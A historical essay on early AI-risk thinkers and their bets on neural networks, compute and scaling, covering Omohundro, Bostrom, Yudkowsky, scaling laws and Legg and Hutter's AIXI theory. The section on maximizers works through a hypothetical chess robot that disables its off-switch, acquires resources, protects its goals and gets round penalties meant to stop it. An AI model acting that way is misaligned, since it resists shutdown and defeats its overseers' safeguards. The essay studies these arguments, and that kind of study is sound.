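# Early researchers who feared AI and bet on neural networks, and how their peers received them

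## Who the early researchers were and what divided the field

AI-risk concern is the belief that advanced AI could plausibly cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, call the work of preventing this "AI existential safety". Few people did that work between about 2000 and 2020, and few of them expected the danger to come from neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal weights. Most of the specialists who built neural networks did not think they were dangerous. A small number of people believed both that advanced AI could end very badly and that neural networks would be a main ingredient of it.

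Two of them, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman. Legg, a New Zealander, had written his doctorate on mathematical definitions of machine intelligence, and Hassabis was a chess prodigy and games designer who had become a neuroscientist. Google bought the company in 2014. Dario Amodei came to neural networks from physics and led research at the laboratory OpenAI before co-founding a rival, Anthropic, in 2021. Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist, also worked at OpenAI and left at about the same time to start the Alignment Research Center. Jacob Steinhardt stayed in academia, studying at Stanford and then becoming a professor at Berkeley. The remaining two worked without the backing of a laboratory. Jacob Cannell, a programmer, argued on internet forums that the brain is a general-purpose learning network, and Gwern Branwen, a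 pseudonymous essayist, collected evidence that networks get better as they get bigger.

The early researchers made different bets on neural networks. Deep learning means training networks with many layers. Researchers who bet on deep learning believed that such networks would be a main ingredient of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most cognitive tasks that people can do, but that new ideas might also be needed. Those who bet on scaling went further and believed that known kinds of network would get most of the way to AGI if given far more computing power and data.

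The people who had worried longest about AI gathered around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, its first mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders meant to build this AI themselves, and the wording did not change until 2007. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the later aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", an idea I. J. Good proposed in 1965. He argued that a machine smart enough to make itself smarter would then find further improvements and soon leave human intelligence far behind.

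The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford in 2005. The economist Robin Hanson started a blog, Overcoming Bias, in November 2006, and Yudkowsky's posts there led to LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the whole scene was closely tied until about 2012 to transhumanism, the movement for using technology to remake human bodies and minds.

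Large-scale funding and a second big laboratory came later. OpenAI opened in 2015 with the support of Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made AI safety a focus area in 2016. GiveWell originally looked into the subject because the stakes seemed high and few others seemed to be paying attention, according to its *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*.

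### Neural networks, and how they looked in 2008

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. Training usually starts from random weights. The program feeds in an example, say a photograph of a cat, measures the error E in the network's answer, and uses calculus to work out how E would change if each weight w moved a little. It then moves every weight a small step downhill:

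new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. Backpropagation computes all those slopes efficiently, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. After enough repetitions the network may classify photographs very well, but nobody has written down a rule for recognizing cats. What the network has learned is spread across its weights in a form that nobody can read directly.

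Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network with a single layer of adjustable weights, in 1957. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out that it could not even learn to tell whether exactly one of two inputs was on, and interest collapsed. Backpropagation removed that obstacle, but the results stayed modest for a long time. In 2008, Gwern already took seriously the argument that neural networks must be able to do what humans do because humans are neural networks, but remembers the networks of that time as unimpressive. Even Jürgen Schmidhuber, among their loudest promoters, had little better to show than a win in a contest on handwritten digits.

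In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network with about 60 million weights in a contest to name the contents of photographs. Allowed five guesses per picture, it missed 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. By 2020 OpenAI had built GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next piece of a text, but it could write passable essays, translate, and do simple sums after seeing a few examples. Opinions from 2008 predate both systems and should be judged by what networks could do then, such as read handwritten digits.

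### The argument from maximizers

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their colleagues mostly did not reason from any existing program. They reasoned from an idealized agent that economists had used for decades. Such an agent has a utility function U, which gives every possible outcome o a number. For each action a open to it, the agent weights the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up:

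EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The total is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Modeling advanced AI this way, with U fixed, is called the utility-maximizer frame.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro illustrated the argument with a chess robot in a ten-minute talk in Memphis in March 2008, the transcript of which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He gave no figures, but invented ones can illustrate the reasoning. Suppose the robot's utility is the number of games it wins this year, it expects to win 100 if it stays on, and there is a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off before the first game.

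- If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90.
- If it disables the switch, at a cost in time of two games, it wins 98 for certain.

So the robot disables the switch, as it would whenever the chance of a shutdown exceeded 2%. It does this because it can't win games while it is off, and the calculation includes no term for survival, fear or resentment.

The same reasoning applies to the other behaviours on Omohundro's list. The robot has a reason to acquire extra computers, because they would let it play more and better chess. It has a reason to improve its own code, because a gain in efficiency would help in every later game. It also has a reason to protect its utility function, because a future version with a different one might stop playing chess altogether.

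Designers could discourage tampering with a penalty. If touching the switch took ten games off the score, tampering would score 88, below the 90 for leaving it alone. Omohundro expected such patches to fail against a capable system, which would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. He imagined designers giving a system a revulsion against editing its own code. The system might then build a proxy to run the altered computations, or write a new layer of software on top of the old one and edit that.

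In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would show these tendencies, which he called "drives", unless designers explicitly counteracted them. He said in the talk that he did not care whether the system used neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He argued that a system with a goal would maximize expected utility, relying on a theorem from economics that an agent can be exploited if it does not act like a maximizer.

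Four years later, Bostrom (2012) set the argument out more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will*, splitting it into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which doesn't imply wisdom, so a brilliant machine might care only about the digits of pi or the number of paperclips in existence. If so, we can't assume that a clever enough machine would see for itself that it ought to be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, such as staying in existence, keeping their goals and acquiring resources, because these help with a wide range of final goals.

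Together, the two give the pi-calculating machine a reason, in many situations, to gather unlimited matter and energy and to remove anything that threatens it. Bostrom noted that humans might be threats and are certainly physical resources. Yudkowsky (2008) had made the same point in a chapter for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, in a line that people still repeat, saying that the AI need not hate anyone, since people consist of atoms it could use for something else. Even a modest goal can lead to this behavior. In Bostrom's example, an agent that has to make just 32 paperclips keeps acquiring resources afterward to check repeatedly that there really are 32, and it stops only if some other action scores higher.

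Bostrom made these claims more cautiously than Omohundro did. He wrote that orthogonality concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, not how easy they would be to build. He thought the exploitation argument gave agents no strong general reason to remove every inconsistency, because a somewhat incoherent agent loses little if it never meets a cunning bookmaker. He also thought that gathering resources might not benefit an agent that lacks cheap technology or faces rivals of similar power. Others rejected the conclusion outright. Mark Waser, for example, argued in 2008 that intelligent systems tend towards ethical behaviour.

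The argument also has an important gap for neural networks. It applies to systems that have a lasting goal and plan well to achieve it, but it does not establish whether training a network on data produces such a system. Omohundro addressed that question mostly by assuming that all self-improving systems would converge on the same architecture.

### What Yudkowsky thought of neural networks

Omohundro did not mind which technique the builders used, but Yudkowsky cared a great deal, and people still argue about exactly what he objected to. In Gwern's account, Yudkowsky never denied that neural networks could work. His main complaint was that they were black boxes, and so far harder to make safe than systems designed from the start to be mathematically tractable. He was wrong about the timing, as was almost everyone else on LessWrong who looked at neural networks in those years.

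Yudkowsky's 2008 writings support the point about safety. His chapter for the Oxford volume called neural networks opaque and hard to make transparent. He feared a world with many mature, powerful AI techniques, none of them usable for safe AI without redoing three decades of work. That December, in the Overcoming Bias post *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) retold a conversation with a man who had asked whether he was using neural networks. "I think emphatically not," he replied. The man thought it wonderful that networks solve problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky answered that not knowing how your AI works is bad, and that even if you could build one that way, you could not predict a good outcome from it.

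Yudkowsky did not side with the older, logic-based AI either. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, passes on a summary of his 17 November 2008 post, saying that logical and connectionist (neural-network) systems are just two of many possible designs. Yudkowsky wrote that traditional logical AI would not yield general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon, and he granted that backpropagation worked well on a wide class of problems. He also called a neural network more analyzable than a logic program, because more of the real work happens inside the machine, where people can inspect it. This seems inconsistent with the complaint about opacity. Much of his irritation was with marketing that treated the failures of logical AI as evidence for neural networks.

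The claim that Yudkowsky was wrong only about timing is harder to defend. The December post lists five schemes for building AI without understanding intelligence, and the first is to buy a supercomputer as fast as the brain and run the most advanced neural-network algorithms on it. Yudkowsky conceded that two of the five, copying a brain part by part and brute-force evolution, would eventually work, but he didn't concede this for neural networks on a supercomputer. He said that belief in such schemes was "not necessarily false". But he also wrote that the connectionists could never ask the logic-based researchers exactly how deductions would produce intelligence, because the same criticism applied to neural networks. The philosopher Colin Allen, commenting on Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, reports that he described the early hopes for intelligent neural networks as "wishful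 thinking".

Yudkowsky could, however, imagine a machine that learned most of what it knew. In a post from the same week, which appears beside Yudkowsky's in their collected debate, Hanson dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of getting human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Yudkowsky asked whether that was not roughly what happens with a human baby. Hanson replied that babies also inherit a great deal of information about which patterns to attend to. Yudkowsky said this was much like his own picture of how an AI works, with rather less built in at the start. But he could not see people creating such a machine without first understanding what they were building.

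In 2023 Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had not expected "stacking more layers of transformers" (the network design behind the GPT models) to lead all the way to AGI, and that GPT-4 had already gone further than he thought the approach would. When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes. He was admitting a mistake about how far the method could go, as well as about timing. Gwern defends him by arguing that "neural networks" covers several waves of research and that Yudkowsky doubted only the latest. Cannell finds this unpersuasive because a preference for safer kinds of AI is not much help if only neural networks ever had a chance of working.

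On the fairest reading, each of them was partly right. Yudkowsky thought neural networks were dangerous because nobody understood them, though he allowed that some network might work some day. He also doubted that anyone would reach general intelligence by enlarging networks they did not understand, a doubt that now looks mistaken.

The forecast mattered because people used it to choose their research. Those who expected a clean theory of intelligence to come first had good reason to study idealized agents, logic and decision theory, as MIRI did. Those who expected AGI to come out of training had better reason to study how actual machine-learning systems behave and go wrong. Legg, Amodei, Christiano and the others shared MIRI's fear but not its forecast, which raises two questions. Did the fear depend on picturing AI as a utility maximizer, so that anyone who gave up that picture no longer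 had reason to worry? And how much did these people influence which problems the safety field worked on before 2020, judging by money, staff, citations and who persuaded whom?

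## Betting on computing power, on deep learning and on scale

Someone who "saw modern AI coming" may have held any of four beliefs, and different evidence bears on each.

- Computing power will keep getting cheaper for decades. Price records test this directly, because the number of calculations that a dollar buys either keeps rising or levels off.
- Learning will beat hand-built knowledge. The best test is a problem that people attack both ways for years while computers get faster. A hand-written program that kept its lead throughout would count against the belief.
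- Neural networks will be a main ingredient of AGI (the bet on deep learning). This belief gains support whenever networks take over another kind of task, and loses it if a different learning method overtakes them.
- Known kinds of network, made much larger, will nearly suffice (the bet on scaling). To test this, researchers train one design at many sizes and see whether it keeps improving, and at what. A plateau that only a new idea could break would count against it.

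Betting on scaling implies betting on deep learning, since a main part of the scaling bet is that neural networks will get most of the way to AGI. Betting on deep learning nearly implies betting that learning will beat hand-building, although someone might expect a hand-written planner to sit on top of a network that processes images and sound. Neither implication holds in reverse. For example, someone can be sure that learning will beat hand-building and still expect the best learning method not to use neural networks.

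Cheaper computing does not imply that any particular AI method will work, and not everyone who expects AGI to be possible thinks it requires cheaper computing. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution* by his former student Moravec (2004). But those who bet on scaling do need cheaper computing, or someone willing to spend a great deal of money, if they expect AGI by any particular date.

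### Forecasts from the size of the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, disagreed with McCarthy because Moravec's own programs could not process camera images in real time. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) sets out his best-known estimate in full, starting from the retina. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec expected home computers to reach that figure before 2030.

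Moravec checked his estimate of the human brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of the estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but the check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction.

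Moravec's earlier forecasts had been too optimistic. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he suggested that machines might equal humans "perhaps by the next decade". He then put the brain's computing power at about 10^12 operations per second, but he raised it to 10^13 in the 1980s and to 10^14 in the 1990s. He had also assumed that somebody would pay for an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, and nobody did. The computers available to AI researchers stayed at around a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, which Moravec used to explain why the field had made so little progress.

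The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a similar date by a different calculation. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he multiplied the brain's 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, which he expected $1,000 to buy in about 2023. His figure for the brain is 200 times Moravec's, but if computing power per dollar doubles every year, a factor of 200 delays the date by less than eight years. Kurzweil halved his estimate for the brain in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005) and left the date at 2023. Forecasts like these can be roughly right despite large errors about the brain, but only if chip prices keep falling.

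The price of computing kept falling. At the end of 2009, Legg (2009) estimated in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that a PC with two high-end graphics cards could perform about 10^13 operations per second. If one such operation counts as one of Moravec's instructions, a desktop machine had a tenth of his requirement with twenty years to spare. Bostrom had argued from the same kind of estimate in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), where he expected superhuman AI within the first third of the century, so AI-risk theorists also knew this style of forecasting.

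Moravec thought faster computers would favour learning over programming by hand. On a slow machine, he wrote, the best program is one carefully written by hand, but a faster machine can run programs with so many adjustable settings that learning tunes them better than an overburdened programmer could. His examples included programs for reading printed text, which relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters in the late 1980s and learned from examples a few years later. But his speech-recognition example learned with Markov tables, a statistical method that does not need a neural network, so his support for learning did not commit him to deep learning.

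Kurzweil came closer, but he did not bet on scaling. He expected people to train large neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand language. But he called brain-level hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and he favoured getting the software by scanning a brain and copying its design.

Moravec argued in *Power and Presence* (1998) that growth in computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. In an exchange with Moravec (1998), Robin Hanson found a weakness in this argument by asking whose computing power he meant. If it was the typical researcher's, Hanson argued, a funder could speed up progress by firing nearly everyone and giving the rest supercomputers. A price trend shows when a machine becomes affordable but not how much a researcher gains from having one.

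### What "The Bitter Lesson" supports

Two decades later, Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding the results of its actions), gave one answer to Hanson's question in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He argued that computers usually don't improve much during a single research project, so researchers who want results in that time build what they know about the problem into their systems. This works for a while, but over a longer period computing gets far cheaper, the hand-built systems level off, and general methods that can use the extra computing power overtake them.

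He drew his evidence from chess, Go, speech and vision. In chess, Deep Blue's massive search through possible moves outdid researchers' attempts to capture human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later. In a government-sponsored speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical programs beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

Sutton's essay assumes that computing keeps getting cheaper. He argues that search and learning beat hand-built knowledge, which is a broader claim than one about learning alone. Deep Blue, for example, won with very little learning. Neural networks appear only as the latest winners in speech and vision, and Sutton notes that even the vision networks keep some built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image. The essay therefore gives some support to the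 bet on deep learning but none to the bet on scaling, which it doesn't argue for. Sutton also picked his four cases in hindsight, and all are successes in fields where it is fairly easy to score a program's answers.

Many people have since used "The Bitter Lesson" to justify ever larger language models, but Sutton disagrees. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that these models do use massive computation, but also absorb a lot of human knowledge from text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

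### The scaling law

The bet on scaling got its first precise evidence for language in January 2020. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and eight co-authors, most of them at OpenAI and Dario Amodei among them, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights to predict text. They measured the loss L, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gave to the word or piece of a word that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted this formula to the results:

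L = (C_c / C)^a, with a ≈ 0.05

Here C is the computing power used in training and C_c is a constant, about 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day. The formula applies when there is plenty of text and the network is the best size for that amount of computing power.

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of about 11%. Going from 1 to 10 petaflop/s-days, for example, lowers the loss from 2.66 to 2.37, which raises the typical probability the model gives to the correct next piece of text from about 7% to about 9%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or roughly a million, times the compute.

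An 11% lower loss for ten times the compute is more significant than it sounds, for two reasons. First, the improvement was regular. The formula held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and the network's shape hardly mattered: a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Second, no network can reduce the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues guessed, very roughly, that the lowest possible loss might be near 1.7. If so, going from 2.66 to 2.37 removes about 30% of the avoidable loss.

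The formula predicts loss, but the bet on scaling concerns ability. Kaplan and colleagues said it was not yet clear whether lower loss would mean better performance on useful tasks, and that smooth improvement might hide sudden changes in what a model can do. They also did not know why the formula held, and five years later *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still described the reason as unclear.

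They also expected the trend to break. Their method of allocating extra compute added so little text that the predicted loss would eventually fall below what a model could achieve with that much text. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, which they described as many orders of magnitude away. A few months later, GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days and stayed close to the trend, as Gwern pointed out in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020).

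Kaplan and colleagues had advised that, with ten times the compute, the network should be about 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 networks and found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced the error in the earlier advice partly to the schedule for shrinking the step size during training. This schedule should match the length of the run, but the 2020 experiments used the same one for every run, which made short runs perform worse than they could have and hid the value of adding text. Most of the 2020 networks were also very small.

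To test their recipe, Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion pieces of text. It beat Gopher, which was four times larger and used the same compute but trained on only 300 billion pieces. The correction also removes most of the clash between Kaplan's two formulas. If text grows with the square root of compute, his formula for limited data gives an exponent of 0.0475, close to the 0.05 of his compute law. The bet on scaling survived their correction, but it now required far more text as well as more computing power.

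### Scaling by reward

Since about 2024, developers have spent much more compute on a further stage, in which a language model practises problems and reinforcement learning rewards correct answers. The curve here has a different shape. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 hours of processor time on such training, mostly on mathematics, and fitted an S-curve to the share of problems solved, R:

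R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R_0 is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that yields half the possible gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. If B is 1, ten times C_mid yields 91% of the possible gain, and another tenfold increase adds only 8 percentage points. The curve forecasts well for a stable training method. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 hours of one run and closely predicted the next 50,000.

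The ceiling is weaker evidence against the bet on scaling than it seems, because part of it comes from the measure, since no model can solve more than 100% of the problems. The formula also holds the model and the training problems fixed, and a larger model had a higher ceiling. The ceiling also depends on technical details, which is more awkward for the bet. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Kaplan had found that design details barely mattered, but some matter a lot in this kind of training.

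Later results are mixed. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size and training settings follow power laws in compute. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the reliability of such forecasts depends on the training problems and the subject tested. Training on mathematics often made a model more likely to solve a problem on its first try but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 tries. On a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, one of their models improved on both measures.

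People close to the work still disagree about what this means. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Amodei saw no break. He told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that reinforcement learning, across a wide variety of tasks, was showing the same scaling as training on text. They disagree partly over what counts as a known method. Reinforcement learning is decades old, so progress from more of it fits the bet on scaling better than progress from a new kind of network would.

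### Who had bet on what

The table goes by what each person had written or put on a slide by the date shown, because in hindsight it is easy to credit people with stronger beliefs than they had stated. "Unstated" means that the text does not make the person's view clear.

| Date | Person | Cheaper computing | Learning over hand-building | Deep learning | Scaling | AI-risk concern in the same text |
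|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Moravec | Yes | Yes | Unstated | Unstated | No |
| 2001 | Kurzweil | Yes | Yes | With other methods | No | No, expected machines to serve people |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky | Unstated | Possible | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| 2009 | Legg | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | A hint |
| 2019 | Sutton | Yes | Yes, along with search | Latest example | Unstated | No |
| 2019 | LeCun | Unstated | Yes | Yes | Unstated | No |
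| January 2020 | Amodei, with Kaplan and colleagues | Unstated | For language | For language | For language | No |
| 2020 | Hinton | Unstated | Yes | Yes | Joked about it | No |
| 2020 | Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Leaning yes | Yes |

Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton are included for comparison because both had spent their careers on neural networks, but neither was warning about catastrophe at the time. Gwern's essay reproduces a 2019 slide in which LeCun pictures intelligence as a cake, with learning from unlabelled data as the cake itself and reinforcement learning as only the cherry on top. The essay also quotes Hinton's joke that, going by GPT-3, the answer to life, the universe and everything is "just 4.398 trillion parameters", though this does not show that he had bet on scaling.

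The last column needs careful reading, because researchers who feared AI might not say so in a technical paper. Kaplan's paper does not discuss catastrophe, but Amodei was already worried about it, and Paul Christiano commented on drafts, according to the acknowledgments. Researchers could bet on deep learning without worrying about AI risk, as LeCun and Hinton did, or worry about it without making that bet, as Yudkowsky did.

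Legg is hard to fit to the definitions because he expected AGI to come from neural networks plus neuroscience. At the end of 2009, when he thought AGI was most likely to arrive in 2025, he wrote that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle any more and that the main problem was finding the right algorithms. He considered the brain a sensible design for an AGI. He thought neuroscientists already had a fair idea of how it learns from reward, but would not explain the cortex soon enough to help. He guessed that "deep belief networks" (an early form of deep learning) or one of several related methods would fill the role of cortex within ten years. This counts as a bet on deep learning because he expected AGI to rely heavily on learned networks, though the fit is slightly loose because some methods on his list were not neural networks. It is not a bet on scaling, because he was still waiting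 for a design. The hint of concern in the table comes from the comments under Legg's post. When a reader told him that the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum strongly disagreed with his dates, he replied, "Let's hope that he's right."

Amodei told Patel that when he first saw the scaling results in 2019 he thought it was "a 50/50 thing", though much more likely than anyone else believed. He also said that he had held the underlying hypothesis since he wrote a memo in 2017. This makes him hard to classify, because the bet on scaling is a belief, and someone who gives it even odds does not quite hold it. But it can be reasonable to act on an idea at even odds if everyone else thinks it very unlikely, so by this account Amodei had good reason to act on scaling in 2019 before he fully believed in it. The account dates from 2026, so it does not count towards his row in the table.

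## DeepMind's founders and the theory of universal intelligence

Shane Legg came to neural networks from a theory of how a perfectly intelligent agent would behave if it had unlimited computing power. He wrote his doctorate in Lugano, Switzerland, under Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who developed the theory. The theory gave Legg an argument that superintelligence would be powerful enough to be dangerous, and several people who worked on it later joined DeepMind's safety research.

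### A number for intelligence

Legg and Hutter surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ in a very large set, and the symbols have the following meanings.

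- π is the agent, meaning any rule that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The rule could be a neural network or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The set contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
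- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Goals enter the formula only here. An environment that pays for winning at chess makes chess the goal.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.
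- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit.

Legg and Hutter weighted environments unequally because nobody can spread equal weight over infinitely many of them. They gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the data deserves the most trust. They capped the total reward to avoid choosing how much value a reward should lose with delay. If each step of delay reduced a reward's value by 5%, for instance, an agent would not plan much more than 20 steps ahead, and some tasks need longer plans.

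Suppose that only two environments exist. One rewards the agent for alternating between "up" and "down", and its shortest description takes 5 bits. The other rewards the agent for winning at chess and takes at least 15 bits to describe. (These numbers are invented, and real descriptions would be longer.) Suppose also that there are two agents, a simple learner that remembers its recent moves and the rewards they brought, and a program that can only play chess.

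| | Alternation (weight 1/32) | Chess (weight 1/32,768) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learner | 0.9 | 0 | 0.028 |
| Chess program | 0 | 1 | 0.00003 |

The simple learner scores over 900 times higher. Legg and Hutter likewise ranked Deep Blue below a very basic learning program because Deep Blue could only play chess.

One weakness of the measure is that K depends on the programming language used for the descriptions. In a language with the rules of chess built in, chess might take 5 bits and alternation 15, and the chess program would then score far higher. Legg and Hutter pointed out that changing the language shifts K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translating program. But a shift of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. They suggested allowing only very simple reference languages, expected the choice to matter little for highly intelligent machines, and admitted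 that nobody had found an elegant solution.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly either, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter thought researchers might estimate Υ by testing an agent on a random sample of environments. They were not sure people would do well, since much of the human brain specializes in handling input from the senses.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

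Hutter had described the agent that maximizes this score in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It became known as AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote it in one line:

a_k = argmax Σ … max Σ [r_k + … + r_m] × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum, which is used for prediction, covers every program q that, given the agent's actions, outputs exactly the observations and rewards in the history. Each program is a hypothesis about the world, and a program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ). Once a program gets an observation or a reward wrong, it is permanently excluded.

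The rest of the line describes how AIXI plans to maximize r_k + … + r_m, the total reward from the present step k to the end of its life at step m. For each action it could take now, it considers every observation and reward that might follow, then every action it could take after that, and so on to step m. It averages over the environment's possible responses and takes the maximum over its own possible actions.

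Legg and Hutter used a story to make a point about luck, and it also illustrates both parts. A man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player gets a note only by saying yes, but doesn't know that the man will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. After twelve rounds, "he always pays" and "he pays twelve times and then shoots" both fit the history. If the shooting adds ten bits to the program, the second hypothesis has 1/1,024 of the weight of the first. Saying yes is then worth 8 × 1,024/1,025, or about 7.99 notes, and saying no is worth 7, so AIXI would say yes and be shot. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence means choosing the actions most likely to succeed, even if a fool sometimes does better.

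No computer can run AIXI. Finding the programs that fit the history would mean running infinitely many of them, some of which never produce their next output, and no general method can identify those in advance. Hutter described the version with a fixed lifespan as "limit-computable", which means that a program could keep revising its answer until it settled on the right one, although nobody could tell when it had. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that the usual version, with an endless future, is not limit-computable. One obstacle is that no such program can always tell whether two actions have exactly the same value. The other is that the standard definition of value assumes the agent survives forever. Leike and Hutter avoided these obstacles by accepting any action within a small margin of the best and by defining value one step at a time. The resulting agent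 is limit-computable but still far from practical.

Researchers have built rough approximations of the theory. Hutter reported one that learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) called the earlier attempts "a mere shadow" of the theory and looked for a mathematical reason. He found that an algorithm's complexity limits its power to predict. The abstract for his thesis defence, USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), concludes that a simple but extremely powerful AI algorithm is impossible. Powerful and complex prediction algorithms exist, but beyond a certain point nobody can prove that a particular algorithm is one of them.

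This result counts against the hope of finding one neat formula that does everything on an ordinary computer, which may help explain why Legg began looking for working designs elsewhere. Deep learning is unaffected, because a network trained by a short program also contains a great deal of information from its data and can therefore be very complex.

### Legg's argument for danger

In the last chapter of his thesis, Legg asked whether building intelligent machines is a good idea, a subject he said researchers treated as almost taboo. He wrote that nobody could rule out superintelligence arriving soon, though he did not claim that it would. He thought even a small probability justified preparing for it, because the effects would be immense.

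He began with the brain's physical limits. A brain runs on about 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time used 10 megawatts. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 75 metres per second, about four million times slower than signals travel along a wire on a chip. He concluded that human intelligence was unlikely to be the best possible. He expected that once someone had convincingly demonstrated general intelligence in a machine, a much larger machine would shortly follow, and then the intelligence explosion that Good had described.

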